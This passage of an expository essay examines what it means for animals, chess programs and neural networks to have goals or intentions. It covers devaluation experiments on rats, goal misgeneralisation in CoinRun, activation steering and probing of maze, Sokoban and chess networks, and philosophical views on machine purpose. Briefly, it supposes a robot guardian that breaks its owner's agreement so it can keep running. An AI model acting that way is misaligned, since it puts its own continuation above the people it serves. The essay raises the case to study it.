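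With enough practice, the habitual process can take over. Rats with moderate training work less for food they have come to dislike, but rats with extensive training may work as hard as before. Two other experiments count against the explanation that such rats simply don't mind the food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats given lithium chloride ate far fewer sugar pellets than rats given salt water, yet the two groups pressed about equally in extinction. Once pressing delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had earlier received amphetamine and now disliked the food visited the food tray less often than rats without the aversion, but their dislike had no detectable effect on their pressing.

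According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal has a representation of the goal in memory when it performs a goal-directed action, but not when it performs a habit.

Brain damage can remove either process and leave the other. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, pressed the lever regardless of the food's value after both limited and extended training. Rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex stayed sensitive to the food's value even after the extended training that makes lever pressing habitual in other rats. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deeper in the brain, also preserves goal-directed pressing after extended training.

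These results show how a habit can hide what a goal contributes by acting as a backup, like Woodward's spare set of genes. Changing the food's value distinguishes a habit from a goal-directed process, because only the goal-directed process responds to the change.

Practice does not always produce a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested rats whose food depended on how many times they pressed. The rats remained sensitive to the food's value after extended training, and their sensitivity seemed to increase. Habits form more readily when food becomes available only after a certain time has passed. Extra presses then bring hardly any more food, whereas pressing twice as fast brings twice as much when food depends on the number of presses. This may be why rats on timed schedules lose track of the connection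 between pressing and food.

### Five failures with people

People seem to have many habits. William James described people taking out their own door key when they arrive at a friend's house. Butterfill mentions a study in a cinema, in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. According to *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* (Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009), goal-directed and habitual control also appear to depend on corresponding brain networks in people and rodents. It should therefore be easy to train people until they ignore what an action is for.

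It has been hard to show that extra practice makes people less sensitive to devaluation, so that they keep working for a reward they no longer want. One experiment, in 2009, did find this effect in 31 people who learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate as much as they wanted of one of them. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one. This was still the only published experiment to show the effect when *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the evidence. The paper also reported five new attempts to produce the effect, two of them repeats of the snack experiment, and all five failed.

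In one attempt, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid mildly unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists. A white rectangle on the left of a screen meant a shock to the left wrist unless the student pressed the left pedal within three-quarters of a second, and the right side worked the same way. Thirty-six students practised twice with each signal and the other 38 practised 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the student that it would get no more shocks. Someone acting from habit would still press the pedal on that side when the rectangle appeared, but the students who had practised more were no more likely to press it than the others.

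De Wit and colleagues had at least 24 people in each group, enough for a good chance of finding an effect about half the size of the one in the snack experiment. Still, 33 presses of a pedal is very little practice compared with years of opening a front door. Telling the students that the shocks had stopped may also have made them think about what they were doing, which people at a friend's door presumably don't.

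Later researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that people played in daily life. Those who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. More engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports habit-like responses after about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and about 30 per cent in another, and they had not yet compared the task with people's habits outside the laboratory.

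Even a clear failure to adjust would be ambiguous, because someone who keeps working for a worthless reward may have either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do badly on these tests, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that they form habits too readily. De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control is the more likely explanation, since the tests do not seem to detect differences in the amount of practice.

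### A goal without awareness

The rat experiments give better evidence for a represented goal than anything about a trapped fox or a growing seedling, but they don't show that the rat is conscious of its goal. Explaining the result requires a state in the rat that stands for the food, carries some record of its value and influences pressing, but it doesn't require the rat to experience anything in that state. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associative theories, in which the thought of a response calls up the thought of its outcome, or the reverse, can capture what people describe as acting on beliefs and desires. Such associations can presumably do this whether or not the animal is aware of them.

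The sugar experiment doesn't show that consciousness plays a role. Even if a rat has to taste the sugar again before it stops working for it, it may not have to feel disgusted. A signal from its gut or tongue could lower the recorded value with or without a feeling. Huxley could have answered James about attention in the same way. Human experiments don't justify assuming a role for consciousness either. Butterfill warns against taking one for granted, and quotes the psychologist Bernhard Hommel's view that conscious experience "does not seem to play a role in ongoing action control", though it probably helps people learn from one another.

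### Running past the coin

If a represented goal needs no consciousness, a machine could have one. Researchers have looked for such goals most closely in machines trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated world and a training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. This is very close to Thorndike's Law of Effect. Such training may give a network's parts functions, as natural selection gave the heart one, but it could just as well produce a set of habits as a represented goal.

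CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained networks on it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Once the networks had become good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places. The character still dodged the monsters, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

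Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something its makers did not intend. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" fitted the network's success equally well, just as "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" fitted the frog's. Once the coin was moved, the two descriptions predicted different behaviour.

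More varied training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels, the network was more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the network to find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network with a special learning procedure went for the coin even after the usual training with the coin at the end. This network had an advantage over the ordinary one because it kept learning in the new levels, though it received no information about rewards there.

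None of this shows that the networks represent a goal. A rule such as "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way" would also carry the character past the coin to the wall, and that rule is a set of stimulus–response links. The word "goal" in "goal misgeneralisation" describes where the behaviour tends to end up. That description is accurate and helps an engineer predict what the system will do next, but it doesn't identify a cause inside the network.

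Making the coin worthless would not help either. The reward is usually a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network, and the finished network never receives it. If the engineers stopped training and set the coin's value to zero, the network would behave exactly as before. By the standard of the rat experiments, even a network that always found the coin would look like an overtrained rat, partly because it has nothing like hunger or taste that could change the coin's value for it. Researchers who want to know whether a network represents a goal therefore have to look inside it.

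### Taking the cheese out of a network

Ulisse Mini and his colleagues did this with a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes how they changed the mouse's route without retraining the network or altering the maze.

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at one layer for a maze with cheese in it, then for the same maze without cheese, and took the difference:

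cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then ran the network with cheese in the maze but subtracted the cheese vector from the activations at that layer, and the mouse ignored the cheese.

Part of this follows from arithmetic. If the mouse is standing where it stood when the researchers recorded the activations, subtracting the difference gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. If the later layers depend only on this one, they cannot respond to the cheese. The same vector also worked in a maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place, which is more informative. Mini and colleagues infer that the vector depends on where the cheese is and not on how the walls run. It carried over only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so it is closer to a representation of cheese near that position than of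 cheese in general.

By Woodward's test, this signal is a cause of where the mouse goes. But it could be a perception of the cheese rather than a goal. A woman who walks past a café because a screen hides it still wants coffee. Subtracting the cheese vector may affect the network in the same way that the screen affects her, or that shields affected the dung beetles. An experiment equivalent to the one on rats would leave the network's information about the cheese intact and change only how much that information attracts the mouse.

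Another edit comes somewhat closer to giving evidence of a represented goal. Mini and colleagues changed a maze so that the mouse could reach the square at the extreme top right, recorded the network's activations, and subtracted those for the original maze. Adding the resulting vector drew the mouse more strongly towards that corner, and a vector from one maze often worked in others. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give to reaching the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. Such a priority would be much more like a goal than a perception is. But this is only their hypothesis. Because they made the vector by opening a path, it may instead encode that a path is open.

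### Planning to push boxes

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a marked square. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a person usually has to think several moves ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that plays the game well also plans ahead. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers didn't build in a model of what each move would lead to or a procedure for searching through possible moves, so any planning it does is learned.

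Bush and colleagues first used probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular piece of information, such as where a box will go next, from a network's activations. They then followed how plans formed in these activations. A probe can find information that a network never uses, just as an engineer might work out the time of day from the temperature of a machine that has no clock. So they also altered these plans and confirmed that this affected the network's behavior.

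The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the network began to benefit from extra computing time, which one would expect of a planner. This benefit would be surprising in a pure stimulus–response system, which already has its response when the stimulus arrives. Bush and colleagues examined how the network builds its plans and found a strong resemblance to bidirectional search, which works forwards from the present position and backwards from the desired one until the two searches meet. The network seemed to do much of this in parallel.

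To work backwards from a box's final square, the Sokoban network needs some state that stands for the box being on that square before the box gets there. This makes it a better candidate for a represented goal than the CoinRun networks, and probably than the maze network, where the edited signal may only have reflected what was in the maze. Bush and colleagues describe their result as the first mechanistic evidence that networks of this kind can learn to plan, but their comparison with a known search method rests on a qualitative analysis. Also, while a rat can stop wanting its food, a network could plan how to get boxes onto marked squares without being able to give up that goal.

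### What if the lever did something else?

Researchers can also change what an action does, rather than what its outcome is worth. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent formally. A system's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and an agent is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper also gives a method for finding agents in experimental data. De Wit and colleagues had made a similar change in their experiment with students. They disconnected an electrode, so pressing one of the pedals no longer prevented anything.

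The definition can be applied to several of the systems discussed so far:

| System | Change | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rat with a goal | Food now comes from a chain, not the lever | It learns this, stops pressing and pulls the chain |
| Rat with a strong habit | The same | It goes on pressing at first and changes with further learning |
| Thermostat | Someone connects its switch to a cooler | It keeps the cooler running as the room gets colder |
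| CoinRun network after training | The controls for left and right are swapped | It runs into the wall on the left |

The thermostat on its own is not an agent by this definition. But an engineer who had known about the cooler would have wired the switch the other way round, so the engineer and the thermostat together do adapt. Similarly, the finished CoinRun network doesn't adapt, but the training process does, because it would have produced a network that pressed the other button if the controls had been reversed from the beginning.

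A habit raises the same problem inside one animal. The stimulus–response link does not change just because the lever has stopped working, but the rat that has the habit can change it, as overtrained rats do when the lever starts giving them pellets they dislike. Whether there is an agent therefore depends on how much one includes in the system and how long one gives it to change. This isn't necessarily a fault in the definition, but the definition alone does not separate goals from habits. Testing in extinction does separate them, because the rat has no chance to learn from the new outcome.

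*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to the definition on other grounds. The method of Kenton and colleagues uses causal diagrams with extra variables for the rules by which ordinary variables affect one another. A researcher can often draw essentially the same situation with or without these extra variables, but the method finds an agent in only one of the diagrams. It also assumes that the researcher already knows which variables represent what the agent values. The 2024 paper proposes instead to measure how accurately one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. The result is a degree rather than the yes or no that Kenton and colleagues' method gives, so a thermostat could be slightly goal-directed.

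A graded measure suits the range of cases better, but how well a goal predicts behaviour depends on which behaviour we observe. While the food is good, a rat with a goal and a rat with a habit may both seek it just as predictably. The difference appears only when someone spoils the food.

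## A chess program: whose purpose is it?

Rats press a lever less after the food it used to bring has lost its value. Many chess programs can pass a similar test. A programmer can lower the value of a queen from 9 points to 0, and the program may give its queen away on the next move, without further practice. By the standard of the rat experiments, such a program acts on what an outcome is worth. But a person set that value, and many people would say that winning is that person's purpose.

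### How the program chooses

A classic chess program gives each position a score. In the simplest scheme, the score is the value of the program's pieces minus the value of its opponent's, with a pawn worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The program works through its possible moves and the possible replies to each, and scores the positions they lead to. It is designed on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that gives the program the lowest score, so it plays the move whose lowest score is highest. Programmers call this rule minimax.

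Suppose the two sides are level and the program is comparing three captures. After each one, the opponent can either take the capturing piece or make a harmless move elsewhere.

| Program's move | Opponent recaptures | Opponent does something else | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | 1 − 9 = −8 | +1 | −8 |
| Rook takes knight | 3 − 5 = −2 | +3 | −2 |
| Pawn takes pawn | 1 − 1 = 0 | +1 | 0 |

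The program takes the pawn with its pawn, because 0 is the highest number in the last column. If it had ignored the opponent's replies, it would have taken the knight. If a programmer sets the queen's value to 0, both outcomes in the first row become +1, and the program takes the pawn with its queen. Real programs look much further ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions. Programmers have found ways to skip most of them.

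The scores in this small calculation count pieces, and nothing in it represents winning the game. A program that plays for pieces still tends to win, because the side with more of them can usually force checkmate. Programmers also give checkmate a huge score, such as 10,000, but for much of a game the search does not reach checkmate. The program does represent a board on which its pawn has taken the other pawn. That board does not exist yet, and the program's record of it helps determine the move, so the board fits the definition of a represented goal. The program represents the disastrous boards just as fully, and only the scores make one board a goal and the others things to avoid.

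### The programmer's purpose

On the mechanistic account of computers, the scores are not goals. A processor consists of tiny switches, and their settings at each tick of its clock follow from their settings at the tick before. Given the program and the position, the switches determine the move. An engineer could trace every step without knowing that the program plays chess. Saying that the computer wants to win is then only shorthand for saying that its builders wanted it to win.

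Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who wrote an early program that learned to play draughts, defended this view in 1960. Norbert Wiener, one of the three scientists who had called homing torpedoes purposeful, had warned that learning machines might act in ways their makers had not foreseen. Samuel replied that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's intentions, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

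The point about switches is Kim's exclusion argument applied to a computer, and it is open to the same replies. If it showed that a chess program's purposes make no difference to its moves, it would show the same about a human player's, because neurons presumably fix those moves too.

Samuel's point about where the purpose came from is better. The programmers' wish to win explains why the machine exists and why a queen counts for 9 points, but it explains less about particular moves. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done. They wanted it to win, but they can't have wanted it to move a bishop to a particular square, because they didn't know the position would arise. Samuel could say that the aim of moving the bishop there followed from theirs, but no programmer ever had that aim, so if it existed anywhere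 during the game, it existed in the machine.

### Midgley on machines

Midgley rejected the mechanistic account of people but accepted something like it for machines. She had pointed out in reply to Dawkins that cars have no purposes of their own. She takes this further in *Souls, Minds, Bodies, and Planets* (Midgley, 2016) when discussing the behaviourist psychologists, who refused to talk about inner life. She thought they failed because nobody can make sense of "a world of machines without users or designers". In her view, thinkers had devised the idea of a machine to go with the idea of someone inside it. On this account the word "machine", like "tool", implies a person whose purposes the thing serves.

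Organisms are different, she argued, because nobody designed them. In *Are we computerised meat?* (1995), a review of her book *The Ethical Primate* in Times Higher Education, J. M. Kerr quotes her as saying that an animal's DNA cannot be its designer, since the DNA is part of the animal. Kerr also reports her contempt for theories that reduce human beings to programs running on computers made of meat.

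Machine functionalism, which Brayford (2022) describes in *In our own image*, is a respectable theory related to these. It defines a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Anything with a state that has the same causes and effects is therefore in the same mental state, even if it is made of Swiss cheese. A chess program shows why this idea is attractive, because it can play the same moves on very different computers. Midgley thought that minds could not be moved so easily from one body to another. She compared putting a prince's mind into a cobbler's body to fitting the inside of one teapot into the outside of another, since people with different nerves and senses would not perceive or feel the same things. Her argument is persuasive about the cobbler's whole mental life, but less so about a plan to trap a bishop, which two players with very different bodies can share.

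One part of Midgley's last book, *What Is Philosophy For?* (2018), is titled "Mindlessness and Machine-Worship". Shand reports in the review *What is Philosophy For? by Mary Midgley* that she treated materialism as only one way of talking about the world and thought that talk based on subjective awareness was equally valid. According to The Tablet's *Verbal reasoning* (2019), she called it "soul blindness" to refuse to accept that reasons and purposes can explain what human beings do. She therefore defends purposes by starting from what people know about their own lives from the inside.

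Midgley illustrates her point in *Purpose, Meaning & Darwinism* with scientists from Alpha Centauri who study human beings and conclude that music exists because it cheers people up. That explanation would fit laughter or football equally well, so it misses what makes music in particular worth doing. Someone who loves chess can likewise explain why it is worth playing, but a program can beat her even if nothing makes chess worth playing for the program.

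### Her pluralism applied to a computer

Midgley's rule for choosing concepts gives more support to ascribing purposes to machines than her remarks about machines do. She held that, in choosing concepts, economy means using "the ones that work" rather than as few as possible. Purposes work well for chess programs. A commentator may say that the computer is attacking the bishop to win the pawn behind it, and spectators can use this to predict its next two moves. An engineer who knew the circuits but not the rules of chess could not learn why the bishop had to move, however long they studied the circuits. Midgley said much the same about a neurologist who studied Einstein's brain without knowing any physics.

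A pluralist need not accept purposes everywhere. Midgley thought Aristotle's followers were wrong to explain falling stones by purposes, because the explanation didn't work there. But by this standard, purposes can explain a chess program's moves, because the explanation works for the program as it does for human players.

She could answer that purposes belong to life and "are not found in a lifeless world". But her own comparison of purposes to aeronautical properties counts against this answer. Birds and insects flew first, but an aeroplane's lift and drag are also real, even though engineers designed the aeroplane. She would need a further reason to say that a designed thing can't have purposes.

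Her best reason is that a chess program doesn't need anything. She wrote that every species has needs, and that some things are useful for meeting them and others harmful. A program that loses a game is no worse off, which is also the core of the biological argument against purposes in machines. Spiked's *Blaspheming against the prophets of scientism* (2014), a review of her work, asks where she could draw the line once she had included animals, plants and even microbes. Need lets her draw it between the microbe and the computer, but that line separates things that can be harmed from things that can't. A pluralist who draws it there still has to accept that "it was attacking the bishop" explains the computer's move as well as it would explain a person's.

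### Searle's man in a room

The American philosopher John Searle thought that such explanations, however useful, were never literally true of a program. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against his rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Since the man is doing what a computer does, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that, as Brayford quotes him, an "appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers only as a tool for studying minds.

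He later adapted the story to chess. The man doesn't know the game, and nobody has told him that the symbols he receives stand for positions. He looks up what to send back, and people outside see excellent chess. He doesn't know that he is playing, so he can't be trying to win.

Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of a system of man, rules and paper, and that the whole system may understand what he does not. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked in an open field, he would contain the whole system and still understand nothing. Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, thought the story persuades people only because it makes the work sound easy. If the man did the search by hand, taking one minute over each of those 1.5 million positions, he would need nearly three years for a single move. Dennett doubted that anyone's intuitions about a process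 on that scale are reliable. Searle replied that handling more symbols, or handling them faster, would still not produce understanding.

The story shows that the man isn't trying to win. But if someone changes the queen's value in his rule book from 9 to 0, the room will start giving away queens, even though what the man wants hasn't changed. So something in the room other than the man's purposes guides its play. Searle could accept this and say that the purpose belongs to whoever wrote the book.

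Searle distinguished three ways of talking about intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something or directed at something. If a man says he is thirsty, he really wants water. A sentence in a French phrase book that means "I am thirsty" is about thirst only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If a gardener says the lawn is thirsty, the lawn only behaves *as if* it wanted water. Searle warned that anyone who treated as-if cases as real would have to attribute minds to everything, because even a river behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way down.

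Searle holds that the symbols in a chess program mean something only to its makers and users. Fodor illustrated this with two programs, one that plays chess and one that simulates the Six-Day War, which could in principle put a computer through exactly the same electrical states. Nothing inside the machine would then make one of its numbers stand for a queen rather than a division of tanks. This is a strong point about what the numbers mean, but it has less force for a computer with a camera and an arm that moves real pieces.

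### Getting the queen out early

Dennett thought there was no deep fact of the kind Searle wanted. Someone playing against a computer could try to predict its moves from its circuits, which is hopeless in practice, or from its program. The easiest method is to assume that it knows the rules, wants to win and will play sensibly. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

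His most famous example was a remark he had heard from the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program thought it should "get its queen out early". Knowing this was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program represented the goal of getting the queen out early.

Such a tendency could arise from the way a program scores positions. Suppose it adds 0.1 points for every square its pieces attack. Bringing out the queen might add ten squares, worth 1 point, while a knight's usual first move takes it from three squares to eight, worth half a point. The program will then tend to bring the queen out first. If a programmer removes the bonus for the queen's squares, the program will tend to leave the queen where it started. By Woodward's test, the bonus is a cause of the early queen moves. There is no separate aim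 of getting the queen out that anyone could change while leaving the rest of the program alone.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that such an aim is real in another sense. Data contain a pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing every item. Anyone who knows about the queen can describe the program's games more briefly, and the regularity was there before anyone noticed it. Searle objected that taking a stance towards something is itself an act of a mind, so the intentional stance can't explain what minds are. Dennett could reply that the pattern does not depend on anyone taking the stance. That seems right, but a pattern can be real without being a cause. A barometer's readings also make it possible to describe a year's storms more briefly, but they don't cause the storms.

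Dennett also denied that human purposes are original in a way that a machine's could never be. He imagined a man who has himself frozen until the twenty-fifth century, with a robot to guard him. The robot has to find energy and make alliances in situations the man could not foresee, so it must form aims of its own. Searle would say that these aims are really the man's. Dennett replied that natural selection built human beings to preserve their genes, so if the robot's purposes are derived, ours are too.

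Midgley's remark about DNA is a good answer to part of this, because the sleeper has wants he can pass on to a robot, whereas genes have none. But the remark doesn't justify Searle's conclusion about the robot. If the robot broke an agreement the sleeper had made so that it could keep running after he died, it would be odd to still call that purpose his.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Matt MacDermott and his colleagues turned an idea close to Dennett's into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure compares a forecaster who supposes that a system has a certain goal with one who thinks all its options equally likely. The following is a simplified version for a single choice. Suppose a program always has four legal moves, exactly one of which wins material. The second forecaster gives each move a probability of ¼. The first gives the winning move whatever probability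 best fits the program's record and divides the rest equally. If *p* is the probability that the first forecaster gave to the move the program actually made, then:

goal-directedness = average of log₂ *p* − log₂ ¼

For a program that wins material 90 per cent of the time, this is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/3) + 2, or about 1.37 bits. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

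| How often the program plays the winning move | Goal-directedness towards material, in bits |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 100% | 2 |

The measure has some sensible properties. It gives the same result whether a pawn and a queen count as 1 and 9 points or as 100 and 900. A system also scores zero for any goal about something it can't influence, so a chess program has no goals about the weather.

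A measure like this has to rule out the "goal" of doing exactly what the thing does, because any behaviour fits it, even a stone's. MacDermott and colleagues do this by allowing only goals about the state of the world, such as the position on the board, and not about the system's own actions. But the program with the bonus for attacked squares would still score well for the goal of having its queen out, although that goal is not one of the causes of its moves.

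Chess programs provide a clear case in which the same forecast holds while the causes differ. Researchers have worked out perfect play for positions with seven pieces or fewer and stored the results in tables. A program may search in the ordinary way until a capture leaves seven pieces, then stop searching and look up its moves. Anyone who supposes that it is trying to win will predict it at least as well after the change as before. Now suppose a programmer sets the queen's value to 0. In the searching phase:

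P(gives up queen | do(queen = 0)) > P(gives up queen)

In the table phase:

P(gives up queen | do(queen = 0)) = P(gives up queen)

While the program is searching, its scores for possible boards cause its moves. Once it switches to a table, the table's entries cause them, and the program no longer compares outcomes. Winning still explains why the table has those entries, just as the electrician's work explains why the button rings a bell. But predicting the program's moves in ordinary games, however successfully, would not show when it had switched from searching to using the table.

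*Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that future work could apply its measure to goals defined over a network's internal states, which would take account of more than behaviour. Even then, a good fit would show only a correlation until someone changed those states and observed what the network did.

### A network that looks ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) made changes of this kind to Leela Chess Zero, which they describe as the strongest neural chess engine at the time. Leela normally combines a network with a search, but they examined only the network that proposes moves. It produces its answer in a single pass, and nobody programmed it to consider future moves. It keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board, so researchers can interfere with one square's activations at a time.

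The researchers used puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead. They replaced the activations on a single square with activations from another position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was unusually large for squares where pieces would land later in the best line. The researchers also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. They then trained a simple probe on the activations, which identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

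Unlike the program with the wandering queen, this network contains something that represents future moves and affects what it does now. The result covers only certain positions, and Jenner and colleagues call it an existence proof. Cruz (2025) extended it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

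Looking ahead also does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to test whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. It attributes the forgetting to learned priors, which are general tendencies, acquired in training, to favour some moves over others. Similarly, a habit and a goal could both influence the same lever press in the rats.

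This makes Samuel's account harder to apply. Leela's programmers decided that the network should learn to win, and wrote the rules by which it learned from games against itself. They did not write the look-ahead, which researchers found later. If the network proposes a knight move because of where a rook will land two turns later, nobody gave it that smaller aim, although people gave it the aim of winning.

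The larger aim, winning, is also harder to locate in Leela's network than in the simple program, where a programmer can lower a queen's value by changing one number. Jenner and colleagues found states that represent future moves, but they didn't find one that represents victory or its value. Someone who wanted the network to lose on purpose would probably have to retrain it.

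## Language models: can they have intentions?

Unlike Leela's network, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) will usually choose bad chess moves if a user asks it to, and go back to good ones if she changes her mind. People also take on purposes at short notice when someone asks them to. But developers first train such a model to predict text, and many critics doubt that a system for predicting words can intend anything.

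### From predicting text to acting

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A simple program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then train it further, for example to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless.

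Making the model an agent takes little more. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), models build towers in a simulated world of blocks. An opening message describes the task and lists the available commands, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. The model writes some reasoning and then a command. An ordinary program finds the command, carries it out in the simulation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If the commands send emails or run software, the same loop acts on the real world.

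People who say that a language model "only predicts the next word" are describing its output and the first stage of its training. They are not describing how it arrives at its probabilities. Any text of *n* words, whoever or whatever wrote it, satisfies this equation:

P(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *wₙ*) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*wₙ* | *w*₁, …, *wₙ*₋₁)

Someone could in principle describe Jane Austen's writing, like a language model's output, by giving the probability of each word after the words before it. She presumably knew where her plots were going, so this kind of description doesn't show whether a writer plans. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, similarly notes that neural mechanisms of some sort produce human speech too. He suggests asking instead whether language models converse for reasons, as people do when they ask a question because they want to know something.

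A better version of the objection is that a model could write "I'm trying to help" without having any goal, by imitating the text it learned from. People with goals wrote most of that text, and it is full of such phrases. What the model writes about its own aims is therefore weak evidence that it has them. As with the rats, the best evidence comes from changing something and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

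### What an intention requires

An intention is a commitment, not just a desire, to bring about an outcome, and it guides the choice of means. The American philosopher Michael Bratman explained the difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and his account is still the usual starting point.

Suppose a man wants to visit his sister on Saturday but also wants to stay at home. So far he has only desires. Once he intends to go, he stops weighing the two options unless something new comes up, and he has to work out how to get there. If the railway cancels his train, he looks for a coach. He also turns down an invitation to lunch on Saturday because he can't do both. It is irrational to intend two things while knowing that they conflict, though not to want them both.

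These conditions are commitment, choice of means, persistence, and consistency with other plans. None of them mentions consciousness or life. In 2022, Hal Ashton drew up a similar list for algorithms, with legal questions in mind. He added that the agent must foresee that its action could cause the outcome, though the outcome needn't be likely or actually occur.

A language model asked to arrange the man's trip might meet all four conditions for a while. It could settle on a train, book a coach when the train is cancelled, and refuse to put a lunch in the calendar for the same day. But its commitment lasts only as long as the text it is working from. The plan would be lost in a new conversation unless a note from the first had been saved in a file. The man might also forget his plan without his diary, though probably not as quickly.

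The requirement that intentions be consistent is harder for language models to meet. Thousands of people may be using the same model at once, and it might be helping a union plan a strike in one conversation and helping the employer defeat it in another. A person who intended both would be badly confused. If language models have intentions, it may be more sensible to ascribe them to the model as it runs in a particular conversation than to the model as a whole.

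### Bob's garage

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for which outcomes an agent intends. Its definition implies that an agent intended an outcome if another action it could have chosen would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

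The definition separates what someone intends from what they merely expect. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the insurance money at 100 and the garage at 30, and doesn't care about the car.

| What is guaranteed | Value to Bob of starting the fire | Value to Bob of not starting it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 0 |
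| He gets the insurance money | 70 | 100 |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 70 | 0 |

If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. Let *U* be the value to the agent, *a* the action it took, *a*′ an alternative and *o* the outcome. The agent intended *o* if, for some alternative:

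E[*U* | *a*] ≤ E[*U* | *a*′, do(*o*)]

People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax. If each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, giving is worth 8 overall. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth only 6, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 12, so she would not give. Ward and colleagues therefore count a set of outcomes as intended together if guaranteeing all of them would change the decision but guaranteeing only some of them would not. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set, but the charity's newsletter, which she also gets, does not.

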